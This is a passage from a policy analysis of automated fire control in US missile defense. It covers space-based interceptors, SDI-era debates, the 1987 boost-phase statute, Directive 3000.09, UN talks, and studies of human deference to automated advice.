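The Space Force also wants orbiting interceptors to hit warheads in midcourse and hypersonic gliders in flight, both of which allow more time than boost. Midcourse lasts 20 to 30 minutes for a missile flying from North Korea to the continental United States. By the same formula, losing 30 seconds of a 20-minute midcourse adds only about 5 percent to the number of satellites needed, and there is time to check the track against ground radars. The difficulty in midcourse is telling warheads from decoys, which faster firing does not make easier.

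A glider that covers 1,000 kilometers at 2.4 kilometers per second is in flight for about 417 seconds. If satellites tracked it the whole way, a 30-second decision would add about 16 percent. But the satellites meant to provide that tracking aren't in orbit yet, and the interceptor would have to dive into the atmosphere, where existing high-altitude interceptors can't work. An officer could reasonably approve glide-phase and midcourse shots even if software fired at boosting missiles, but a single firing rule for the whole constellation would apply the tightest deadline to all of them.

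### The argument over the president in the 1980s

Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative raised the same question. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, Robert Cooper, the head of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, suggested that computers might have to decide whether to fire at Soviet missiles during boost. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the President that he was out of the decision. George Keyworth, the White House science adviser, answered that he certainly hadn't told him. In 1987, Congress passed a law requiring an affirmative human decision before a boost-phase defense could open fire.

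Computer scientists also worried about whether anyone could trust the software. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned in 1985 from the program's advisory panel on computing for battle management and published his reasons. He argued that programmers could not know in advance how Soviet missiles and decoys would behave. He also argued that other software becomes reliable as people use it and fix the mistakes they find. Nobody could test this system under realistic conditions before the war it was built for, and the battle would be over too quickly for anyone to correct a fault.

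The panel he had left replied that a looser design would help, with groups of weapons working mostly on their own. A failure in one group would then not bring down the rest, and engineers could test each group separately. Lisa Porter makes a similar case for decentralized control of Golden Dome. The argument addresses the size of the software well but surprise less well, because identical programs can all make the same mistake when the enemy does something unexpected.

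Congress had also asked its own research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to analyze the software. Parnas sat on the advisory panel for the resulting study, *SDI* (1988), though the agency alone was responsible for its conclusions. The agency called dependable missile defense software "a formidable challenge" because realistic testing was difficult. It also judged that the system had a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It noted that telephone networks had become dependable only after long use.

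Simulation has improved greatly since then, and Golden Dome's first stage is meant to stop a limited attack, an easier task than Reagan's shield had. Parnas's central point still holds for a large attack by Russia or China, which nobody can rehearse. It also applies when a human makes the decision, because an officer with ten seconds can only approve what the software shows her.

### Brilliant Pebbles

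Brilliant Pebbles, a design from the late 1980s, would have put thousands of small interceptors in orbit. Each would carry its own sensors, so it wouldn't need a separate layer of satellites to find targets. Once people on the ground switched the constellation on, each interceptor would detect launches, choose a target and attack largely on its own. The human decision would come before the attack, as it does when an Aegis captain activates a rule for automatic fire.

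According to Stein and colleagues, two leading advocates, Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, optimistically allowed 600 seconds to stop an SS-18 when they sized a constellation of interceptors in 1990. On that assumption, taking 30 seconds to decide whether to fire would have increased the constellation's size by only about 12 percent. But the 600 seconds included the period in which the missile releases its warheads, so an interceptor arriving near the end would stop only the last one or two. The missile's motor burns for less than half of the 600 seconds.

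Supporters were also optimistic about speed. Most proposals assumed interceptors that flew at 6 kilometers per second, but the technology available when Boeing began work in 1987 would have reached about 1. The Clinton administration ended Brilliant Pebbles in 1993, before any interceptors were deployed. The program is good evidence that engineers saw autonomy as the natural way to meet the boost-phase deadline, but it provides little evidence about whether that kind of autonomy would have worked.

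### The present competition

The Space Force chose 12 companies in its current competition: Anduril, Booz Allen Hamilton, General Dynamics Mission Systems, GITAI, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Quindar, Raytheon, SciTec, SpaceX, True Anomaly and Turion Space. When Guetlein said in August 2026 that all of them would continue past the first of their four tests, he hadn't yet seen the results.

The field has since narrowed, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarized in CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. Officials dropped SpaceX, Turion and General Dynamics from the group writing software to control the armed satellites because their work fell short at the first milestone. They also dropped Booz Allen and Firefly Aerospace, SciTec's owner, from the group building the hardware that fires an interceptor from a spacecraft. SpaceX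 is still competing on hardware. Mint's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX out of key Golden Dome contest* lists Anduril, Lockheed Martin and True Anomaly among the remaining companies.

Jamison (2026), in *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, reports that the first flights should take place in 2027. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space-policy group, told Scientific American that she expects a test by 2028 "just to be able to say we checked that box". Hitting one target on a planned day would show that an interceptor can work, but very little about how firing decisions would be made across a constellation.

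Little about fire control is public. Defense Daily reports that in 2025 the Space Force asked industry for ideas on fire control, treating it as a separate part of the program alongside interceptors and ground equipment. In July 2026 it chose the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory as the independent adviser that keeps the companies' designs consistent. Officials have not disclosed whether the software would wait for a human decision, or for how long.

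The people who will operate Golden Dome are still working out how it would run. Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026) describes a series of planning sessions on this question, with about 300 participants. Col. Kevin Stonerook, the deputy commander of Joint Task Force-Gold, said "there's a lot we still have to figure out".

Guetlein's selectable automation setting may offer less choice for boost than for other shots, because the Pentagon has to choose the size of the constellation years before a commander uses the setting. If it bought 1,600 interceptors, enough to stop one Hwasong-18 with automatic firing, a commander who wanted 30 seconds to decide would have only 44 percent of the interceptors needed. For many launches, no interceptor would be close enough to reach the missile. Guetlein has said the Pentagon will buy interceptors only if they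 prove affordable and scalable, which favors the smaller constellation and therefore a firing rule that leaves no time for a human decision. The Pentagon could avoid this by deciding how much decision time it wants, and saying so, before it sets the number of satellites.

Some experts doubt that space-based interceptors could stop missiles during boost even without a delay for a human decision. Defense Daily's *Boost-Phase Missile Defense From Space Almost Impossible, Former Trump Officials Say* reports that two former Trump administration officials rejected boost-phase defense from orbit on physical and technical grounds. One of them, Michael Griffin, shares Porter's view that Golden Dome needs full autonomy. Guetlein maintains that such a defense is physically possible and that the open questions are cost and scale. Lamb and colleagues' figures fit his view for a few slow-burning missiles,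 but stopping ten Hwasong-18s would take 16,000 interceptors even if the decision to fire took no time.

### Shooting at the wrong rocket

A system that fires within a minute of launch might hit a rocket that isn't attacking anyone. Stein and colleagues warn that a system with a 15-second firing time could intercept peaceful space launches, or fire at the small sounding rockets scientists use to study the upper atmosphere.

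Such mistakes would be rarer than with low-flying targets. Countries other than the United States attempted about 100 orbital launches in 2024, far fewer than the flights in US airspace on a single day. If, for illustration, software mistook one in a thousand of these launches for an attack, it would do so about once a decade. But the interceptor would hit another country's rocket, probably over or near that country's territory and possibly with a crew aboard. That country's leaders would have to judge quickly whether the shot was an accident or the start of a war. China's leaders would have some reason to suspect a deliberate attack, because a constellation built against North Korea would also threaten China's nuclear missiles, as Lamb and colleagues point out.

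Advance notice of launches could help keep a boost-phase defense from firing at a harmless rocket. The United States and Russia have agreed to tell each other about tests of their long-range missiles, and many countries announce space launches. Software could hold fire on a rocket launched at the announced place and time. But notices do not always reach the people who need them. In January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from Norway, and Russian radar crews took it for a possible missile from a US submarine. Norway had given notice weeks earlier, but it never reached the crews. The alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin. The Russians had several minutes to see that the rocket was heading away from them, but a boost-phase defense would have had to fire before then. An attacker could also disguise a real strike by announcing it as a test or space launch.

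Software could also ignore rockets whose paths don't lead toward the United States. This would rule out many space launches, but an early track gives only a rough direction, and Lamb and colleagues note that a missile can veer partway through its burn. Waiting for a better track uses up the time an officer would have had to decide. The rocket's appearance may not help much either. Russia's Dnepr space launcher used the first two stages of the SS-18 and flew from the same silos, so in its first minute it would have looked almost exactly like the missile the defense was built to stop.

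The strongest safeguard is to keep automatic fire switched off until the President or a commander declares an alert, much as the designers of Brilliant Pebbles intended. If the system were active for two weeks a year, it would encounter about four foreign space launches a year instead of 100, and other governments could agree to postpone theirs. However, Golden Dome's first stage is partly meant to deter a surprise strike on the country's leaders, and a system that is off until someone declares an alert can't stop one. Leaving it on all the time would cover that case, but the software would then have to decide whether to fire at each foreign launch.

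## What do law and policy let a fire-control system decide?

A 1987 US law that still appears to be in force forbids federal agencies to develop a boost-phase defense that can open fire without a human decision. Congress has set far fewer limits on other missile defenses. The Pentagon sets most of those limits itself, in a directive that President Trump ordered it to update in June 2026. No treaty deals specifically with automatic missile defense.

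### The human-judgment standard

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023 and covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its central requirement is that any such weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

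The directive doesn't define "appropriate". US diplomats said at UN talks in 2018 that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment doesn't require a person to control every shot. By that standard, an Aegis captain exercises judgment by approving a rule for automatic fire, testing it against local air traffic and deciding when to activate it, even though nobody approves individual launches.

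The requirement concerns what a design allows, and a crew can have the means to exercise judgment without using them. In 2003, Patriot crews could destroy an interceptor in flight, but they had been trained to trust the software. The directive also calls for suitable training, doctrine and procedures, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It requires a weapon to stop or seek operator input if it can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. This rule is directly relevant to the 2003 shootdown in which a Patriot interceptor launched at a false track hit an F/A-18.

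Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes the directive's list of ways these weapons can fail, which includes human error, malfunctions, lost communications, coding errors, jamming, false signals and decoys. Several of these contributed to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Gettysburg error. An enemy who launches a large salvo will probably also use jamming and decoys, so several failures could occur at once.

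### The exemption for missile defense

The Pentagon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before it formally develops an autonomous weapon, and again before it fields one. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, are the same at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Emil Michael, who used the 90-second scenario to argue for an autonomous response, is the under secretary for research and engineering, so under the 2023 text he would help decide whether the Pentagon could develop an autonomous weapon.

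The Department of Defense's 2012 text exempted supervised defenses from this review if they were used for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption covered static defense of manned installations and onboard defense of manned platforms such as ships. The 2023 revision kept the core of this exemption and added "networked" defense of platforms with people aboard. It also created a separate exemption for supervised systems that protect deployed drones and robotic vehicles.

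A missile defense that fires by itself has to meet five conditions to qualify:

1. **An operator supervises it.** Someone must be able to step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the system fails.
2. **It fires at materiel**, meaning equipment rather than people. Missiles and drones clearly qualify. A crewed aircraft probably does too, since it is equipment, but the pilot's presence makes the case less comfortable.
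3. **The attack is time-critical or a saturation attack.** Either is enough, and the directive gives no number for either. A sea-skimming missile that leaves 16 seconds to decide is surely time-critical. A single propeller drone detected ten minutes away is neither, although the same automatic mode might fire at it.
4. **The defense is local.** The text gives no distance.
5. **There are people at the place it defends.** This fits the idea of self-defense, because the crew or garrison would die if the system waited too long.

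An exempt system still has to meet the human-judgment standard, undergo testing and legal review, and operate under the commander's rules of engagement. The exemption seems to depend on how the Pentagon intends the weapon to be used, so a system that mistakenly fired at a friendly jet would still be exempt.

### Four systems under the exemption

The Pentagon hasn't published rulings on particular missile defenses, so the table is one interpretation of how the text applies to systems that fire without a person's approval.

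| System | Can an operator stop it? | Is it local defense of a place with people? | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | Seems exempt |
| Patriot battery at an air base | Yes, within seconds | Yes | Seems exempt |
| Remotely run homeland site | Only while the link works | Yes for a military base, doubtful for a city | Depends on its task |
| Interceptor in orbit | Doubtful during boost | No | Seems necessary |

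The warship fits best because its crew supervises the system from aboard the ship under attack. The 2012 wording left a gap because a cruiser often fires to protect an aircraft carrier some distance away, which isn't onboard defense in the ordinary sense. The word "networked" seems to close that gap. The Phalanx gun also fits, but supervision is limited because the operator has only seconds to stop it.

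A Patriot battery that protects an air base from ballistic missiles also meets all five conditions. It is harder to say whether the exemption covers a battery that protects a city, as Patriots did in Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. A city is full of people, but armed forces don't usually call a city an installation. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers a battery that moves with an army column, since its defense isn't static. Whether the same equipment meets the conditions could therefore depend on where it is used.

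This problem is more acute in Lozano's plan for homeland batteries with few soldiers. There may be nobody at the launchers, but that probably doesn't matter, because the condition concerns the place being defended. An officer in Nevada could also count as the supervisor of a launcher near Los Angeles. If the link between them failed and the launcher kept firing, however, it would have no supervisor and would lose the exemption. The 2012 directive addressed a similar danger by barring semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets after losing communications. An Army site that followed that rule would stop firing when an enemy jammed its communications, which is the outcome that advocates of full autonomy most want to avoid.

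An interceptor in orbit fails the conditions most clearly. Nobody is aboard, and it would defend a continent against missiles launched thousands of kilometers away. The exemption for protecting unmanned vehicles might cover an armed satellite that shoots at something attacking it, but not one that shoots at long-range missiles. If an officer approved each target, the interceptor would be semi-autonomous and wouldn't need the review. If software fired by itself, the interceptor would need the review whether it engaged missiles during boost, midcourse or the glide phase.

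A weapon that needs senior review can still be approved, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a review has taken place. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through one. Human Rights Watch reports that when campaigners asked in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual systems. The review has to come before "formal development", and the Pentagon could argue that companies' current prototypes for Golden Dome haven't reached that stage.

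The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance*, the secretary must then tell Congress's defense committees within 30 days why the Pentagon issued the waiver, which weapon it covers and how long it is expected to last. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. A system that fits an exemption needs no waiver, so the Pentagon wouldn't have to notify Congress of an automatic homeland battery under this rule if it decided that a city counts as an installation.

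### The rewrite that Trump ordered

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a national security memorandum calling for faster military use of AI. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), it requires an updated directive on autonomous weapons and "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had 90 days, which ran out on September 3. No new text appears to have become public since then.

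If the Pentagon dropped "local" and the requirement for people at the defended place from the exemption, a battery protecting a city would easily qualify, and even an interceptor in orbit might. In the 2023 revision, adding the word "networked" was enough to cover a ship that defends its neighbors. A new version could therefore exempt many more systems from review while leaving the human-judgment standard unchanged, so the exemptions deserve as close a reading as the standard.

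Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week after the memorandum (Gallego 2026). He worried that a quick revision might speed up fielding, cut testing short or weaken commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The questions his office published include how the Pentagon would prevent autonomous systems from firing on US troops, and whether enemies might deliberately cause such incidents so that the United States would lose its bases and overflight rights abroad (Senator Gallego's office 2026). Patriot's record makes both questions reasonable. If an enemy planted false tracks that led a battery on an ally's territory to shoot down an airliner, the ally could withdraw its permission for the battery to stay.

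Other US military guidance leans toward more autonomy. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports. The doctrine also describes "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply any.

Americans for Responsible Innovation instead wants Congress to set a minimum decision time. Its April 2026 proposal would give an operator at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, because the group believes that approval in less time is a formality. Commanders could waive the minimum, and it wouldn't apply to time-critical defenses, which would include most of the systems discussed here. Many of those systems could spare five seconds, though. Even in the earlier Hwasong-18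 example, a five-second delay would increase the number of satellites needed by only about 10 percent.

### The 1987 law on boost-phase defense

The directive is Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change or waive, but Section 224 of Public Law 100-180, from December 1987, is a statute. The U.S. Code's *Weapons development and procurement schedules* (2017) prints its full wording in the notes to what was then section 2431 of Title 10. Under it, no federal agency may "plan for, fund, or otherwise support the development of" command and control systems that would let a strategic defense start firing at ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". In the post-boost phase, a long-range missile releases its warheads.

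The ban therefore applies when an agency plans or pays for the software. It doesn't cover midcourse or terminal defenses, so Aegis and Patriot can keep their automatic modes. It probably doesn't cover a glider once its booster has burned out. The phrase "appropriate level" also leaves room for someone below the President to make the decision.

The statute still appears to be law. Congress has since renumbered section 2431 as section 4205, and the U.S. Code's notes to that section, *Weapon systems for which procurement funding requested in budget*, still include section 224, though only in summary. The editors mark several nearby provisions as repealed, one as recently as December 2025, but not this one. Congress also had chances to remove it in 1996, when it repealed another section of the 1987 act that had barred deploying missile defenses without specific authorization, and in 2011, when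 it repealed a limit on the program's foreign contracts.

Section 224 appears to have outlasted Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Its heading refers to "SDI architecture", which a government lawyer could cite to argue that it ended with the program, but the rule itself doesn't mention the initiative and has no expiry date. Its description of the forbidden software also closely fits a boost-phase layer of Golden Dome.

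It is less clear what counts as an affirmative human decision. A person who only watches and could stop the launch hasn't made one, so the ban seems to rule out systems with only a human on the loop. An officer who approves firing at a group of ten missiles rising from one country probably has made one, since she is ordering fire at an attack she can see. The loosest reading would also accept a decision to switch on the whole constellation during a crisis, which is how the designers of Brilliant Pebbles intended the system to be used. But someone switches on every automatic weapon, so on that reading the statute would forbid almost nothing. Three years before Congress passed it, senators had also objected to the idea that computers might decide when to fire, which is further evidence against the loosest reading.

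Congress prohibited the development of software that would *permit* firing without a human decision, and the "fully automated" option in Guetlein's selectable setting would permit it even if no commander ever chose that option. Golden Dome could comply by omitting the option for boost-phase shots and keeping it for other targets, but that would require a separate setting for each type of target, which Guetlein hasn't promised.

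The statute doesn't specify how long a person must have to decide, so an officer who approved a launch in ten seconds would comply, though allowing those ten seconds would require a somewhat larger constellation. If Stein and colleagues are right that the Congressional Budget Office's estimate leaves almost no time for a decision, the defense in that estimate would be very hard to run within this law.

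Neither Golden Dome's managers nor members of Congress appear to have discussed section 224 publicly. They may not need to, because Guetlein no longer treats the orbital layer as essential, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*. If he goes ahead with it, Congress would have to repeal or amend the statute before anyone could lawfully build the fully autonomous version that Lisa Porter wants.

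### Who may make the decision under the 2026 defense act

Congress has added a newer rule about who controls missile defense. Trump signed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 on December 18, 2025 (Goss, *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*), and Section 1653 bans privatized or subscription-based interception. The Progressive Policy Institute's *The Good the Bad and the Ugly in the NDAA* (2025) connects the ban to a consortium including SpaceX that had reportedly proposed selling the government access to a missile defense for a recurring fee.

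Section 5516 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibition on privatized or subscription-based missile defense intercept capabilities*, requires the armed forces to own and operate any missile defense that physically destroys its targets. Only federal officers, federal employees and members of the armed forces may decide to target, authorize a launch or engage. The definitions are broad, covering interceptors and directed energy, and targets including missiles, projectiles and aircraft.

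Congress almost certainly didn't mean to forbid missile defenses that fire by themselves, including the Phalanx, although a literal reading would do so because software isn't a federal employee. The section is about contractors, and a sailor who puts the gun in automatic mode can reasonably count as the person who made the decision. The literal reading is still a problem for a system in which no one in government made a recognizable choice to fire.

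The rule has a more practical effect on the remote batteries that Lozano described. A contractor could maintain the launchers but couldn't approve shots from the hub. It is less clear what happens if a contractor's engineers write the threshold at which the system switches to automatic fire. The decision is plausibly a military commander's if she understands and approves the threshold, but her claim to it is much weaker if she accepts a default she has never examined.

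Other parts of the act support Golden Dome but don't settle who decides to fire. The House Armed Services Committee's *The FY26 NDAA* lists Trump's executive order among those the act writes into law. Congress also asked for a threat assessment, budgets, test schedules and quarterly progress reports, and tied some Pentagon travel money to the delivery of an independent study of space-based missile defense. These requirements would give lawmakers a chance to ask about firing authority, but they mainly concern cost and progress.

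For fiscal 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), as reported in June, has sections on expanding the supply of air defense interceptors and on an alternative path for testing new weapons. The testing section could matter here because the directive relies on testing to catch the kind of mislabeled track that led to the aviators' deaths in 2003, and a faster path would leave less time to find rare errors.

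### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they told a group of experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any government can block a text.

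The Congressional Research Service notes that a growing number of countries want a ban or binding rules on autonomous weapons. Russia has opposed a new treaty and considers existing law sufficient. The United States has also resisted a treaty. It joined Australia, Britain, Japan and others in proposing draft articles that would mainly restate the law of war. Under these articles, a weapon would be unlawful if nobody could use it without striking civilians indiscriminately. France and Germany have supported banning weapons that operate outside any human control and regulating other autonomous weapons.

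China has endorsed a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but its 2018 definition covered only weapons that operate without human involvement for the whole mission and that no one can stop once they have started. A missile defense with an off switch would fall outside that definition, including Aegis, Patriot and probably even an orbital constellation.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, proposed limits that would affect missile defense more. It recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it suggested restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting how long and over how wide an area the weapons operate, keeping them away from civilians, and making sure a person can intervene. It recognized that ships and bases already use automatic air defenses.

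A warship in the open ocean that turns on its automatic mode for a few minutes against incoming missiles could meet these limits fairly easily. A battery near Los Angeles would have trouble because airliners are always flying nearby. An interceptor constellation left on all year would have the most trouble because it would cover much of the earth, including civilian rocket launch sites. The Red Cross can only recommend these limits. Even if the Geneva talks adopted them, they would bind only the governments that accepted them, and the United States has shown little sign of wanting to.

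## Can a defender gain time without giving the machine the decision?

The argument for letting software order the shot rests on four premises, though its supporters seldom state all of them:

1. The engagement window is shorter than the time a person needs to decide.
2. The defender can't lengthen it.
3. Software decides well enough.
4. Letting a missile through costs more than shooting at the wrong thing.

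Whether all four conditions hold depends on the attack. A supersonic missile skimming toward a warship in an empty ocean during wartime comes close to meeting them all, while a drone over Virginia in peacetime does not.

### Is the window shorter than human decision time?

Robertson, who commanded the destroyer USS Carney in the Red Sea, said that detecting a missile, deciding whether the ship could engage it and checking that nobody was on deck took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds", Task & Purpose reports. His crew engaged Houthi weapons 51 times. This is a commander's recollection, not a measurement, but it suggests that the ten seconds per approval in the earlier examples was realistic, if a little optimistic. At 20 seconds per approval, one officer could approve shots at five gliders in the ship's 104-second window, compared with ten gliders at ten seconds each.

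The premise is therefore false for a single glider, doubtful for a supersonic sea-skimmer that leaves 16 seconds, and true for a large salvo if someone has to approve every shot separately. During a missile's boost phase, the defender can gain decision time by adding satellites. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates in The Cipher Brief that an orbiting interceptor would have roughly 150 seconds to strike. Giving a person 30 of those seconds to decide would take 56 percent more satellites.

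### Is a two-second approval a decision?

An officer can press a button in two seconds, but she has made the decision herself only if she would have refused had the software been wrong.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, some of it wrong, from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9 percent for members of the public of similar age and education. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18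 percent.

Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets also rejected correct advice in about 44 percent of trials, but this figure is probably much too high. They counted advice as followed only if the cadet changed an answer, and judging by the number of trials, they seem to have included rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found much more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Their 135 participants watched eight images flash past, each marked as enemy or civilian, and then had to recall how one of them was marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 percent to 54 percent, barely better than guessing. Participants had unlimited time to think, and the task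 wasn't meant to copy real targeting.

The cadets were trained and could check the advice against features they had learned to recognize, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. An officer who sees only the software's label is in much the same position as those participants, and giving her 30 seconds instead of two would not help much. A second radar or a list of expected flights would help more.

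Time pressure may still make people's mistakes worse. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) examined doctors who estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images. When they gave up a sound estimate for bad AI advice, their average error was about 19 points without time pressure and 28 with it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure didn't make such mistakes more frequent. The number of cases was small, and none of these experiments timed a trained crew approving missile tracks.

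A two-second approval can be a real decision if the officer has watched the track for a minute and is only waiting for the target to come into range. If the track appeared two seconds ago, her approval adds almost nothing. The five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would not fix this, because she could spend all five seconds looking at a label she can't check.

Supporters of delegation can fairly reply that an officer with a veto also makes mistakes. Suppose she catches 92 percent of wrong labels but refuses 5 percent of correct ones. In a raid of 100 missiles with ten friendly jets nearby, software that mislabels one jet in ten would target one of them. She would probably save that jet, but she would also let five missiles through without a shot. Now suppose there are two missiles among 1,000 airliners, and the software mislabels one airliner. She would probably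 save the airliner and let through only 0.1 missiles on average. Her veto would therefore be harmful in the raid but very useful in ordinary traffic.

### Can the defender lengthen the window?

Golden Dome is partly an attempt to gain time without giving the machine the decision. At a Reagan Foundation event, another panelist told Guetlein that his job was to give the President "more time and more options".

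Earlier tracking gains the most time. In the ship example, satellites would more than triple the 104-second window. A radar ship 200 kilometers closer to the enemy would extend it to about 188 seconds, but the Navy would have to put that ship in greater danger and defend it too. Dahlgren, quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Golden Dome Puts Development of Space Sensor Layer in Focus*, says that "you can't do hypersonic defense" without sensors in space. That is more true of defending a continent than of defending a carrier group. The satellites are still years from completion.

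Authorizing junior crews in advance to fire is a much cheaper way to gain time. If the ship's officer has to spend a minute calling headquarters, she has only 44 of her 104 seconds left. But she knows less about the wider situation than headquarters does, and her mistake could widen a war. Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that nuclear forces have faced such questions for 70 years and settled them through doctrine and law, not software.

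Approving a raid in groups saves more time as the raid grows. If 50 ballistic missiles and ten slow, low tracks approach together and each approval takes ten seconds, an officer who approves the ballistic missiles as a group and the others one by one needs 110 seconds. Approving all 60 individually would take 600. But with group approval, nobody checks whether the 50 tracks are labeled correctly.

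Software can also sound an alarm while a person decides whether to fire, as Israel's warning system does. If a radar tracks a glider from 400 kilometers, the people at its target have about 167 seconds to reach shelter, even if no interceptor launches. False alarms are the main drawback, since people who have repeatedly run to a shelter for nothing may respond more slowly to the next alarm.

Shelters, hardening and dispersal reduce the damage from a missile that gets through, so an officer can risk waiting for a better track, even though they don't add any time to decide. An air force that spreads 24 jets over four airfields may lose six to a missile instead of all of them, though it has to pay for fuel, crews and defenses in four places. Concrete shelters are expensive too, but they also protect against later raids and carry no risk of shooting down an airliner by mistake. They do little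 to protect a city from a nuclear warhead.

Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson also want NATO to be able to destroy launchers before they fire, though they acknowledge that attacking first risks escalation and miscalculation. Such a strike would ease the pressure on the battery crew, but political leaders would have to decide in a hurry whether to order it.

Supporters of letting the machine decide can rightly answer that satellites and shelters take years to build, while the missiles already exist, and that an attacker can jam radars or send more missiles to take back any time the defender gains. But commanders could delegate authority to subordinates, define groups of targets and set up alarms long before the satellites are ready. These measures would also keep working if the satellites failed.

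### Tower 22 and Langley

Two failures to stop slow drones show how much a defender can lose for reasons other than the weapon's speed. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe both as failures after detection, one of authority and the other of identification, though the details are less clear-cut.

Drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. Gopalaswamy and Dant say that the base detected them but couldn't determine their purpose, and that nobody had the authority to act. Authority was certainly a problem, because Section 130i, the law that lets the Pentagon act against drones at home, covers nine kinds of mission, and not every base has one. But Lopez writes in *DOD Better Now at Defending Domestically Against Unmanned Systems* that the department also had little ability at the time to detect, track or defeat the drones.

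Confusion over authority persisted. Army Times' *Bureaucratic confusion leaves DOD sites exposed to drones, DOD IG says* reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in January 2026 that major bases still lacked protection, apparently because officials were unsure which bases the policies covered. Seventeen nights was plenty of time to decide, and faster software would not have settled whether the base commander was allowed to fire.

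A drone attack on Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, killed three soldiers on January 28, 2024. Officials told reporters the next day that the crew had mistaken the attacking drone for a returning American one, according to The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*. The Army's investigation found other failures too. A Washington Post article in Stars and Stripes (2025), based on the investigation, reports that an intelligence warning arrived about 90 minutes before the strike. At 5:31 a.m., four minutes before the explosion, the radar screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew were following the American drone with their camera as it landed.

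Nobody told the base to take cover. An enlisted soldier was leading the night shift instead of an officer, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". Four months earlier, Army headquarters had refused the base's request for a weapon that could shoot down drones, as well as a better radar. The base had only electronic equipment to disable or divert drones.

An automatic firing mode would have had no interceptor to fire. An automatic alarm for any unidentified object approaching the base might have given the soldiers most of those four minutes, but with many false alarms, because the radar couldn't tell a drone from other objects. Junior crews also need practice using their authority, or they may hesitate as this one did.

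Tower 22 still offers some support for automation. The crew worked 12-hour night shifts and was exhausted, whereas software does not tire. Automatic fire could have been sensible if the base had had a suitable weapon and no crewed aircraft had been nearby, because the most likely mistake would have been shooting down an American drone.

### Does software decide well enough?

Tests can show how fast a system responds, whether its links work and how often it hits familiar targets. With enough recorded air traffic, they can also show how often it mislabels an ordinary flight. Failures against rare types of raid are harder to find. If software fails against one type of raid in 10,000, testers who try 3,000 types at random have a 74 percent chance of seeing no failure.

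An enemy who discovers one type of deceptive attack that works can use it every time, against every battery that runs the software. A failure rate from random trials is therefore a poor guide to how the software will perform against deception. The Pentagon can hire people to attack the software in exercises, which is more useful than random trials, but they may miss a method that the enemy finds.

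In Ukraine's Operation Spider Web in 2025, small commercial drones launched from deep inside Russia made surprise strikes on airbases up to 5,000 kilometers from the front, according to testimony published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025). A firing rule that covered only the direction of the front would have ignored them, while one that covered every direction would also have applied to all the ordinary traffic around the airbases.

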